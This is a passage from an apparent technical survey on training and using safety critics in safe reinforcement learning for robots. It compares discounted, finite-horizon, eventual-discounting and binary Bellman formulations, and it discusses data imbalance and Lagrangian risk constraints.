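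A critic that labels every state unsafe satisfies both the probability and margin equations in every environment. With $\rho=1$ everywhere, the right-hand side of the probability equation is $\mathcal{I}(s)+(1-\mathcal{I}(s))\cdot1=1$. Any constant below the lowest value of $\ell$ solves the margin equation, for example −100 if $\ell$ stays above that.

The true violation probability is the smallest solution of its Bellman equation with values between 0 and 1, and the true margin is the largest solution of its own. Any other exact solution therefore errs towards false alarms. False alarms are safer than missed violations, but a critic that marks every action as unsafe is useless for choosing between them. A network that satisfies the equation only approximately can err in either direction.

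These extra solutions exist only if there is some state from which a run can continue forever without a violation. If every run is certain to end under every policy, and the critic's value at the end is fixed at 0, the violation probability is the only bounded solution. The delivery robot's task meets both conditions, so its critic needs no discount. A humanoid robot that has to stay upright indefinitely has no natural end to its runs.

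### What a discount factor does to the numbers

Srinivasan and colleagues multiply the next state's value by $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ in the training target. This makes the update a contraction, but it gives a failure certain to happen $n$ steps from now a value of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^n$ instead of 1.

| Steps until a certain failure | Score at 0.95 | Score at 0.99 | Score at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
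| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.0000002 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, an action that is certain to cause a failure in 50 steps scores $0.95^{50}\approx0.077$, so a shield that rejects actions scoring above 0.1 would accept it. The discount can also give the more dangerous of two actions the lower score. An action with a 10% chance of failure at the next step scores $0.95\times0.1=0.095$, so a backup policy that minimises this score would choose the action that is certain to cause a failure in 50 steps.

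The discounted score is still a probability. It is the chance that the failure happens before the run ends, if each step has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending the run for some unrelated reason. Such runs last about 20 steps on average when $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so choosing a discount factor amounts to assuming how long the system will operate.

Discounting can only lower the danger score, so it makes the critic more likely to miss dangers. Lowering the threshold compensates for this at some distances but overcorrects at others. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* that no simple rule connects the discount factor to the threshold needed for safety, and that cautious thresholds leave the system fewer actions to try while learning.

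Limits on discounted cost in a CMDP have the same weakness. Suppose a violation costs 1 and the expected discounted cost must not exceed $d$. A violation within the first $H$ steps adds at least $\gamma^H$ to a run's discounted cost, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation within }H\text{ steps})\le\frac{d}{\gamma^H}$$

For $d=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=300$, the bound is $0.01/0.049\approx0.20$, so a designer who reads the limit as a 1% chance of violation can be wrong by a factor of up to 20. A policy can come close to this bound. One that breaks the rule at step 300 in 20% of its runs has a discounted cost of 0.0098 and meets the limit, while one that breaks it immediately in 2% of runs has a cost of 0.02 and fails, even though it breaks the rule a tenth as often. Beyond about 458 steps, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the probability of violation.

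To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1% over 300 steps, the designer would have to lower $d$ to about 0.0005, which is far too strict for early violations. A limit of exactly zero avoids this problem. Ganai and colleagues prove that a state's expected discounted cost is zero if and only if the policy stays safe from that state on, since any violation adds to the cost. But a learned critic rarely outputs exactly zero, and with a discount factor of 0.99, an output of 0.001 could mean a certain failure about 690 steps away.

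### Discounted margins

In 2019, the roboticist Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted form of the margin recursion, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use as their main baseline. With positive margins meaning safe, it is

$$M(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\big\{\ell(s),\,M(s')\big\}$$

The update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and its solution approaches the true margin as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a different discounted form with a tighter contraction, which can make learning converge faster.

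When $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation gives the present margin direct weight, which can hide a later failure. Suppose a robot keeps a margin of 1 for 50 steps and then fails with a margin of −1. The equation gives the starting state a value of $1-2\gamma^{50}$, which is +0.85 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and −0.21 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The critic trained at 0.95 would therefore classify a state that leads to failure as clearly safe. In this example, the sign is wrong when the failure is at least 14 steps away for $\gamma = 0.95$, 69 for 0.99, and 693 for 0.999. The error always overstates safety, because the present margin is never lower than the lowest margin from the present onward.

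The usual remedy is to begin training with a moderate discount factor and raise it towards 1. The early phase gives the critic a stable starting point, and the later phase reduces the distortion caused by discounting. Convergence slows as the discount factor rises. The contraction guarantees that the error halves within 14 full updates at 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Chen, Li and colleagues describe stability and accuracy as coupled, since both depend on the discount factor.

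They separate the two by using longer stretches of recorded runs. Their method draws a random number of steps $n$, with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and takes the worst margin actually observed over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$ it also takes into account the critic's estimate for the state reached at the end; otherwise it ignores that estimate. The update is a contraction with factor

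$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^n]=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}$$

Their main experiments set both parameters to 0.99, which makes this factor about 0.5, so each full update roughly halves the error. Raising $\lambda$ towards 1 brings the solution closer to the true margin without changing $\delta$.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. On flat ground, the discounted baseline, with its discount factor raised from 0.9 to 0.99, gave on average 22% of the longest possible warning before a violation, and it misclassified as safe 49% of the states that led to one. The multi-step critic gave 99.98% of the possible warning and misclassified 0.2% of those states. The discount probably explains little of this gap, because a one-step version of their method, which amounts to the undiscounted recursion, did nearly as badly as the baseline, with 26% and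 47%. After 2,000 training steps, the one-step methods had apparently not carried information about falls far enough back in time.

The advantage was smaller on the physical robot. When the researchers threw balls at it, the multi-step critic gave 74% of the possible warning, against 14% for the baseline, but still missed 31% of the states that led to a violation. For balance on flat ground, a setting that looked only two steps ahead on average gave the best warning time. The researchers suggest that noisy sensors made the longer predictions less reliable. Their method evaluates the policy that produced the recorded runs, so its output is not the margin the safest policy could achieve.

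El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, move the discount inside the minimum. They work in continuous time and mainly on reaching a target, but note that the same argument covers avoiding an unsafe region. In discrete time, the equation for avoidance becomes

$$M(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\,\gamma M(s')\big\}$$

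The equation's solution is the lowest value of $\gamma^t\ell(s_t)$ along the run. Because $\gamma^t$ is positive, it doesn't change the sign of $\ell(s_t)$, so the solution is negative exactly when the run enters the unsafe region. The update is also a contraction, so the solution is unique and gives the correct boundary between safe and unsafe states for any $\gamma$ below 1.

The discount instead shrinks the values toward zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, the failure at step 50 in the earlier example now has a value of −0.077. The sign is right, but a network with an error of 0.1 could easily get it wrong. Over an infinite horizon, even a large safety margin shrinks toward zero, so no state can have a positive value. Every state that stays safe forever has a value of exactly 0, and the critic cannot distinguish a narrow escape from a wide one. A finite horizon keeps some positive values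 but limits how far ahead the guarantee extends. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, and the learning procedure computes its training targets from a known model of them.

### Eventual discounting

A discount does no harm if it applies only when timing is irrelevant. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) developed this idea in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* for temporal-logic tasks that a run satisfies by visiting an automaton's accepting states infinitely often. Each visit earns a reward of 1 and multiplies later rewards by $\gamma$. Other steps apply no discount, so the time between visits does not reduce the return.

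In one of their examples, action A always satisfies the formula and leads to an accepting state every second step. Action B satisfies it with a lower probability, say 0.6, but then visits an accepting state at every step. Under ordinary discounting at 0.99, A has value $1/(1-0.99^2)\approx50$ and B has value $0.6/(1-0.99)=60$, so the learner picks B, which fails in 40% of runs. Under eventual discounting, A has value 100 and B still has value 60.

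Voloshin and colleagues also bound the remaining error. Let $V^\pi$ be the policy's value under eventual discounting, and let $O_\pi$ be the average number of visits to accepting states in runs that go on to fail. Then

$$\big|(1-\gamma)V^\pi-\Pr(\pi\text{ satisfies the formula})\big|\le\log(1/\gamma)\,O_\pi$$

The policy with the highest value falls short of the best achievable probability by at most $2\log(1/\gamma)$ times the largest $O_\pi$ over all policies. If failing runs visit accepting states at most 10 times on average, the bound is 0.2 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.002 at $\gamma=0.9999$. The bound is vacuous if some policies can visit accepting states any number of times before failing, because such policies can look successful for arbitrarily long. With finitely many states and actions, the largest $O_\pi$ is finite, though possibly large.

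This error disappears for safety properties. Goodall and Belardinelli train their backup policy using eventual discounting, with a cost of 1 for entering an unsafe state of the product MDP. If the automaton stays in its "broken" state after a violation and the cost continues there, every violating run has a total cost of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, whether the violation occurs at step 5 or step 5,000. A run without a violation has no cost, so multiplying the expected cost by $1-\gamma$ gives exactly the violation probability.

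But the steps before a violation then have no discount, so the extra solutions return. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, 2024) identifies this problem in a common family of methods that use two discount factors and allow one of them to be 1. The equation has only the correct solution if the values are 0 in every region that a run cannot leave and that contains no accepting states. In a safety problem, the unsafe states play the role of accepting states, so these are the regions where the system stays safe forever.

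A table of values that starts at zero meets this condition automatically. Exact updates from zero give the probability of a violation within one step, then within two, and so on, and these probabilities rise to the true one. A neural network can stop meeting the condition even if it starts at zero, because a training step for one state also changes its outputs for others. To preserve it, the designer would have to identify some of the permanently safe regions and hold the outputs there at zero.

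### A stack of finite-horizon critics

A fixed horizon avoids the problem of multiple solutions without a discount. In the model-free version of their method, Goodall and Belardinelli train a sequence of critics $Q^{(0)},Q^{(1)},\dots$, each covering one step less than the one before it:

$$Q^{(i)}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{C(s'),\;Q^{(i+1)}\big(s',a_{\text{safe}}(s')\big)\big\}\Big]$$

$C(s')$ is 1 if the new state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $a_{\text{safe}}(s')$ is the backup policy's action. The last critic covers only one step, so it learns directly from observed violations. Each earlier critic's training target uses the output of the critic after it, back to $Q^{(0)}$. No critic's target depends on its own output, so a wrong value cannot sustain itself the way it does for the parked robot.

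$Q^{(0)}(s,a)$ is the probability of a violation within $H$ steps if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy then takes over. The shield compares this probability with the current risk budget. The backward calculation of $Q^{(0)}$ is the same one Abate and colleagues made with a known model, except that it uses sampled transitions instead of transition probabilities.

A violation after step $H$ does not count, so Goodall and Belardinelli need an assumption to get a guarantee for the whole run. They assume that whenever the probability of ever violating the rule reaches the permitted level, the probability of violating it within $H$ steps does too. Their example is a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will hit it within a bounded time.

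This assumption fails for slow hazards. Suppose a worn part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a violation at each step. A violation is certain in the long run, but its probability within 100 steps is only 0.1%. With a limit of 1%, a critic with a horizon of 100 steps would rate the state as safe, and the horizon would have to be about 1,000 steps for the probability to reach the limit.

Goodall and Belardinelli suggest lengthening the horizon until the system is as safe as desired, or starting from the longest distance between the automaton's initial state and an accepting one. A longer horizon requires more critics. The tabular version, which they prove converges, needs 1,000 tables for a horizon of 1,000, and information about a failure moves back only one step from each table to the next. For image-based tasks, they instead estimate the finite-horizon probability by simulating many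 short futures in a learned world model.

### Binary critics

Castellano and colleagues keep the undiscounted equation, extra solutions included, and restrict the critic's values to 0 and 1. They assume deterministic dynamics and a finite set of actions. Their critic $b(s,a)$ is 1 if failure is unavoidable after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if the system can still avoid failure forever:

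$$b(s,a)=\mathcal{I}(s)+\big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\min_{a'}b(s',a')$$

Their main theorem describes every solution. One solution labels everything as unsafe. For any other solution, let $C$ be the set of states with at least one action labelled 0. A policy that takes only actions labelled 0 stays in $C$ forever and never fails. No state outside $C$ can reach $C$.

This follows almost directly from the equation. If $b(s,a)=0$, then $s$ is not a failure state and the next state must have an action labelled 0. The same holds for every state after that, so a safe action is always available. No action can lead from a non-failure state outside $C$ into $C$, because the equation would label that action 0, which would place the state in $C$.

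This rules out solutions that exclude part of a safe region if the system can get from that part to the rest, but it does not guarantee the largest possible safe set. If a robot can operate safely in either of two buildings with no passage between them, one solution labels all of one building unsafe. As with the general recursion, a wrong value function that satisfies the equation exactly can label safe states unsafe, but not unsafe states safe.

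To keep the critic from learning the solution that labels everything unsafe, Castellano and colleagues supply data known to be safe, such as states near an equilibrium or runs of a trusted policy, and fix its label at 0. The algorithm then collects new transitions by choosing at random among the actions the critic currently labels 0. It labels each transition using the right-hand side of the equation and keeps those labelled unsafe in the training set. It trains the critic until every label is predicted correctly. Training changes the critic, and the labels depend on the critic, so the algorithm recomputes them and repeats the process until they are all consistent.

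They tested this on a simulated pendulum that has to stay above the horizontal, with five possible torques and episodes of at most 200 steps. The known-safe data was a small grid of states and actions near the upright position. They compared the binary critic with the discounted margin critic of Fisac and colleagues, using a discount factor of 0.9999 for the margin critic, and trained both with five random seeds. The binary critic caused fewer failures during training and kept almost every test episode safe, even though its policy chose at random among all the actions labelled safe. The margin critic was completely safe only with its most conservative thresholds, which left its policy fewer actions to choose from.

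With a discount factor of 0.9999, a failure 200 steps away keeps 98% of its weight, so the discounting of distant failures may not be the main reason for the margin critic's difficulties. Slow learning may matter more, since a contraction with this factor is guaranteed to halve the error only after about 6,900 full updates. The experiment covers only one system with two state variables, an angle and a speed.

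The theorem's guarantee requires the equation to hold in every state, but the algorithm checks it only on collected transitions. A single wrong label outside those transitions could break the chain of safe actions. Noise is a bigger problem, because if any chance of eventual failure requires the label 1, then every action in many noisy systems must be labeled 1. For the delivery robot, driving around the electrical room when wet carries a 2% risk and would get the same label as driving straight through it.

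### Comparing the options

| Equation | Noise in the dynamics | Horizon | What an exact solution means | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted violation probability | Allowed | About $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps | Chance of a violation before a random stop | Understates distant dangers |
| Discounted margin, factor raised towards 1 | None, or a worst-case disturbance | Grows as the factor rises | A mixture of present and future margins | Overstates the margin; slow near 1 |
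| Margin with the discount inside the minimum | None | Unlimited | Correct sign, shrunken size | Distant failures barely differ from zero |
| Eventual discounting | Allowed | Unlimited | Violation probability, after rescaling | Needs zero values in permanently safe regions |
| Finite-horizon stack | Allowed | $H$ steps | Chance of a violation within $H$ steps | Many critics; blind to slow hazards |
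| Binary equation | None | Unlimited | Whether an action keeps the system in a safe region | Needs known-safe data; no degrees of risk |

Finite-horizon critics are the most direct choice when runs have a known maximum length and the safety requirement is stated as a probability. If every run is certain to end but could take a long time, the undiscounted probability equation is simpler, because one critic is enough. Eventual discounting suits runs without a natural end if the designer can identify some permanently safe states and hold their values at zero.

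A margin equation is also an option when the dynamics are close to deterministic, and long recorded runs can help information about failures spread. The binary equation fits a narrower set of problems, in which any failure is unacceptable, the dynamics are nearly noise-free, and the designer already knows a safe starting point. If an existing algorithm requires an ordinary discount, the discount factor $\gamma$ should be high enough that $\gamma^n$ stays close to 1, where $n$ is the longest delay, in steps, between a dangerous action and the violation it causes.

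## Training the critic on data with few failures

The critic has to learn from recorded experience, where failures are scarce, whichever Bellman equation it uses. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* points out that the safety signal gets sparser as violations become rarer. The critic therefore gets the fewest new examples of failures when the policy is nearly good enough to use.

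### The training loop

Srinivasan and colleagues call their 2020 method SQRL, for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning", and its training loop is typical. At each step, the system stores the state $s$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the yes-or-no failure signal. These records form a replay buffer, from which the training algorithm draws random batches. For each record it computes the one-step target $y$ given earlier, which uses the critic's score for $s'$ and a next action $a'$, and then the loss

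$$\tfrac12\big(\hat Q(s,a)-y\big)^2$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic. The score inside the target comes from a target network, a copy of the critic that follows it with a delay. The delay keeps the target nearly still while the critic moves towards it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same target and loss.

The squared loss suits a probability because the average of the targets minimises it. If 2 of 100 similar records lead to failure, the best output is 0.02. With absolute error, the best output would be the median, which is 0 whenever fewer than half of the records lead to failure.

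### Whose safety the critic measures

The loop does not specify which next action $a'$ goes into the target. This choice determines whether the critic learns the violation probability of the task policy, which is trained to maximize reward, of the shielded mixture that the system actually runs, or of the safest policy.

Suppose a robot has to pass ten doorways. At each one it can take a quick way, with a 2% chance of a violation, or a slow way with none. Its task policy always proposes the quick way. A shield rejects any action that scores above 0.05 and makes the robot take the slow way instead. With an exact critic of each kind, the shield behaves as follows:

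| Policy that the critic measures | Rejected at doorways 1–7 | Rejected at doorway 8 | Rejected at doorways 9–10 | Violation probability for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Both ways | Quick way | Neither | 4% |
| Shielded mixture | Quick way | Quick way | Neither | 4% |
| Safest policy | Neither | Neither | Neither | 18% |

At the first doorway, the task policy's critic gives even the slow way a score of 0.17, because the task policy would take the quick way at the other nine. The mixture's critic takes the shield's later interventions into account, so the slow way is accepted. The safest policy's critic scores each action as if the robot will be careful after the current doorway, so every quick way scores 0.02 and the shield never intervenes.

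SQRL's critic estimates how likely the task policy is to fail when the actions the critic rejects are removed. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all the data would be too pessimistic. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, so a safe action can look dangerous because unsafe ones followed it. SQRL therefore keeps a second, smaller buffer of recent runs in which the critic filtered the policy's actions, and trains the critic on those runs.

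Recovery RL's critic also measures a mixture, that of the task policy and the recovery policy. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this can make the shield reject actions from which the system could still recover. RECREG's critic measures the backup policy, so the set of accepted actions grows towards the largest possible one as that policy improves. (In their experiments section they describe Recovery RL's critic as measuring the task policy, but Thananjeyan and colleagues train it on the mixture.)

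In the doorway example, the robot doesn't need to reject the first quick way if it is careful later, but a fixed threshold of 0.05 at each doorway lets the risks add up to 18%. RECREG therefore needs a risk budget that divides the permitted risk among the steps. An equal division would allow 0.005 per doorway and rule out every quick way. The mixture's critic already accounts for later risks, but it has to be retrained whenever the task policy changes.

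In Goodall and Belardinelli's small test environments, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, while the results of other methods, including Recovery RL, varied more. RECREG also trains its task policy differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic.

### Where the failures come from

Recovery RL starts from offline data that contain deliberate violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot in various positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In another task, a robot arm has to pull out a red block without toppling its neighbours. Here they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise to the controls when it was near the block. People can supervise such violations, and the data need not show the robot succeeding at its task.

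Performance on the block task was much worse without this pre-training. Turning off the critic's later updates hurt performance less. The main experiments used 20,000 recorded transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good results. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a surgical robot. The other methods that had a critic received the same offline data, so the advantage came from how Recovery RL used the critic.

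SQRL collects its failures in a cheap pre-training phase before it moves to a harder task. During pre-training it favours actions that score just below the rejection threshold, so that the data cluster around the boundary between safe and unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks:

- An agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits or by going the long way round. It fell in 1% of attempts while learning.
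- A four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and a robot without a safety critic fell about three times as often.
- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it was overly cautious, and the unconstrained policy performed the task better.

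Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted failure probability stays below the threshold throughout training on the new task. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover everything the robot meets later, and that every non-failure state has an action leading to another non-failure state. The second assumption is less likely to hold when the new task involves faster running. The third is false for a car one step from an unavoidable collision, because every action leads to failure.

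A third source, which requires no failures, is reusing each recorded move for every automaton state, as RECREG does. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short way 1,000 times, driving through the electrical room when dry and around it when wet. The log contains about two violations and about 900 dry drives through the room. Relabelling those drives as wet turns each into an example of a violation. This works only if a wet robot moves as a dry one does. The 2% risk of drifting into the room must still be estimated from about 100 wet runs, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

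Training must keep using the failures the system has collected, even when safe transitions far outnumber them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* keeps safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers, so the critic continues to train on old failures after new ones become rare. According to the paper, a critic trained from a single buffer can stop recognising some kinds of failure.

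Such balancing inflates the critic's risk estimates unless the loss corrects for the weighting. If one run in 500 fails and half of each batch comes from failing runs, each failing record has about 499 times its natural weight relative to records from other runs. A state with a true risk of 2% then gets a score of about 0.91. The error is on the cautious side, but a threshold of 0.05 no longer corresponds to a 5% risk.

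### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the critic cautious by changing its loss. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps reward estimates low for actions that are rare in the data, and reverse its sign so that estimates of danger come out high. The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

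The last term is the usual squared loss. The term with weight $\alpha$ lowers the scores of actions in the data and raises those of actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose. If the critic is a table and $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of the data from state $s$ with action $a$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

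where $y$ is now the average target for that state and action. Suppose the data contain two actions equally often, the policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, and $\alpha=0.5$. The score of the common action rises by 0.4 and that of the rare one falls by 0.4. The average over the policy's choices rises by 0.32, so the critic is conservative on average, but it can still make a particular action look far too safe. A shield checks actions one at a time, so this matters.

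During training, the system samples up to 100 actions and looks for one that scores at most

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C\big)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.03$ and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. It is zero in the first round and negative whenever failures exceed the limit, so the system will often simply take the lowest-scoring action.

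The main theorem bounds the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability,

$$V_C^{\text{new}}\le\chi+\zeta+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. The limit $\delta$ restricts how far one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk at any state from switching to the new policy for one step. The bound falls as the critic's overestimate grows and rises when larger policy updates are allowed.

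The experiments used $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, which make the term for policy updates about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee beforehand only that $\epsilon_C$ is at most 2. At that value, the overestimate $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28 to bring the bound down to $\chi$, but the critic's scores cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these settings unless $\epsilon_C$ is far smaller. If it were 0.01, an overestimate of about 0.14 would be enough.

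The proof also requires every executed action to pass the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. The proof's central inequality concerns discounted totals, so a failure at the last step of their 500-step episodes counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted weight.

The method was tested on five simulated tasks: two with different vehicles avoiding traps, two with a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it or without leaving a marked area, and one with a four-legged robot walking without falling. Failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, and task rewards were similar or better. A constrained policy method and an ensemble of 20 critics also reached nearly zero failures, but took longer to do so. With $\chi=0$ there were still "quite a few failures" at first, and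 the average fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes.

Changing $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 5 barely affected performance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the added loss term. Seeding the buffer with 1,000 hand-labelled records reduced failures further in the car task.

### Caution from several critics

Recent methods also have to counter the bias from choosing actions by their scores. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.10 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.02 on average, so a backup policy that minimises the score tends to choose an action whose risk the critic underestimates. If the training target uses this lowest score, the error spreads to earlier states.

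*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration (2026)* presents a method that records high-cost regions and adds an extra cost there to counter the critic's underestimation. The extra cost shrinks when the critic starts to overestimate. *COP-Q (2026)* describes two other methods, CAL and ORAC, that deliberately estimate costs on the high side.

A common alternative is to train several critics and use the more pessimistic estimates. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning (2026)* uses the highest of four cost estimates, which the paper calls a heuristic. The receding-horizon critic combines its ensemble's estimates using conditional value at risk, an average over the worst part of a distribution. Both approaches add caution where the estimates differ, but critics trained on the same data can all underestimate the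 same danger.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration (2026)* trains each critic to predict quantiles of the total cost and drops the lowest ones before averaging. This works well for costs that accumulate but is less suitable for a violation that either happens or does not. With 25 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is the 98th percentile, so a violation with a probability below 2% leaves every quantile at zero.

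*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) compares several of these ideas on two simulated tasks and a physical one, in which a robot arm plugs in a USB connector. Its own critic is evidential, meaning it outputs a risk estimate and a measure of how well the training data support that estimate. The robot switches to a recovery policy if the risk is too high or the support too weak. The alternatives are a single SQRL-style critic, an ensemble, and dropout, which repeats the prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off. Each table cell gives the share of failing runs that the critic missed, then the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

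| Critic | Block removal, familiar conditions | Block removal, changed conditions | USB, familiar conditions | USB, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SQRL-style | 23% / 7% | 39% / 29% | 42% / 19% | 49% / 35% |
| Dropout | 26% / 10% | 46% / 16% | 33% / 21% | 60% / 23% |
| Ensemble | 14% / 5% | 37% / 15% | 18% / 25% | 57% / 15% |
| Evidential | 8% / 6% | 27% / 12% | 18% / 14% | 43% / 9% |

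SQRL's critic still helped when Shithil and Liu paired it with their recovery policy, reducing unsafe events during USB training from 56 without a filter to 35. The evidential critic reduced them to 15, but only to 32 without its uncertainty estimate, so most of its improvement over SQRL's critic came from treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous. Each figure is an average over three physical training sessions of three hours each.

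The evidential critic can underestimate risk because it learns log-odds instead of probabilities. If 10% of the targets for an action are near 1 and the rest are near 0, and they are clipped to 0.99 and 0.01, their average log-odds correspond to a risk of only 2.5%. The uncertainty estimate may compensate for this, but the risk score alone would not be conservative.

### Signs of a badly trained critic

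A critic that rejects everything may have learned the all-unsafe solution of its Bellman equation, or its training may have relied too heavily on data from reckless behavior, failure-heavy batches or a large penalty. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if $\alpha$ is too large, no action would pass and the robot would stop, so they limit the search to 100 samples. A simple check is to count how many actions the critic rejects in runs known to be safe. Changes in how often the critic intervenes during training are also informative. In one representative USB session, interventions became steadily rarer with the evidential critic but fluctuated with the SQRL-style one.

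The critic can also make the opposite error and predict almost no risk in situations that the data do not cover. Tests in familiar conditions cannot reveal this error. In the USB results, the ensemble missed 18% of failing runs in familiar conditions and 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning (2026)* avoids relying on risk scores in unfamiliar situations by treating it as a failure when the system leaves the region that its learned model predicts well. The system then learns to avoid unfamiliar states, including harmless ones.

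A low average error can hide both faults. If one run in 500 fails, a critic that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 0.002 against the outcomes. When conditions changed in the USB task, the dropout critic's Brier score (a mean squared error for probabilities) improved from 0.29 to 0.12, but the critic detected 40% of failing runs, down from 67%. A low Bellman residual can also be misleading, because a wrong solution can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly.

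Errors matter most near the rejection threshold, where a small change in the score can change the decision. In a simple emergency-braking task, where the true boundary of the feasible set can be computed, the cone-constrained method's critic followed that boundary over most of the state space. For larger systems, a designer can start test runs from states that score near the threshold and count the violations.

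It also helps to record which policy was in control when a violation happened. If it was the task policy, the critic missed the danger. In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was unable to prevent the violation.

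## Using the critic to restrict a policy

A safety critic gives the risk of each action, but the designer still needs a rule for using that risk to restrict the policy. The rule can penalize the policy for risk during training, reject actions that are too risky, limit the total risk in each run, or build safety into the values that the task policy learns. This section assumes that the critic is exact, but the four approaches still give very different guarantees.

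Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability of a violation if the backup policy takes over in state $s$, and let $\rho(s,a)$ be the probability of a violation if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ before the backup policy takes over.

### Putting a price on risk

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ acts as a price per unit of risk. Rao and colleagues state the resulting problem as

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

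where $J_r$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_c$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. With Geibel and Wysotzki's single cost per run, $J_c$ is the violation probability. The critic here measures the task policy's own risk, and training favours actions with a high expected reward minus $\lambda$ times that risk. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the measured risk is above $d$ and lowers it while the risk is below.

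The exact solution meets the limit, but the policy may exceed it during training, even with a perfect critic. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and fails 10% of the time, the slow route earns nothing and never fails, and the limit on failures is 5%. The best permitted policy takes the shortcut in half of its runs. But with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the failure probability, the shortcut is worth $1-0.1\lambda$, so training favors always taking it when $\lambda$ is below 10 and never taking it when $\lambda$ is above 10. As $\lambda$ moves back and forth across 10, the policy can alternate between a 10% risk and no risk. The risk may average 5% over training even though the final policy has a 10% risk.

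The limit also applies only to the average over starting states. A policy meets a 5% limit even if it fails in half of its runs from one in ten starting states, as long as it never fails from the others.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested PPO-Lagrangian, a common method of this type, in small environments where every state fits in a table. In a simple gridworld, it earned the full reward and kept 97.4% of runs safe, above the required 95%. In a larger gridworld, where the agent has to cross a bridge over lava, it earned no reward. In a small version of Pacman, it usually collected the food but avoided the ghost in only 89% of runs, below the required 99%.

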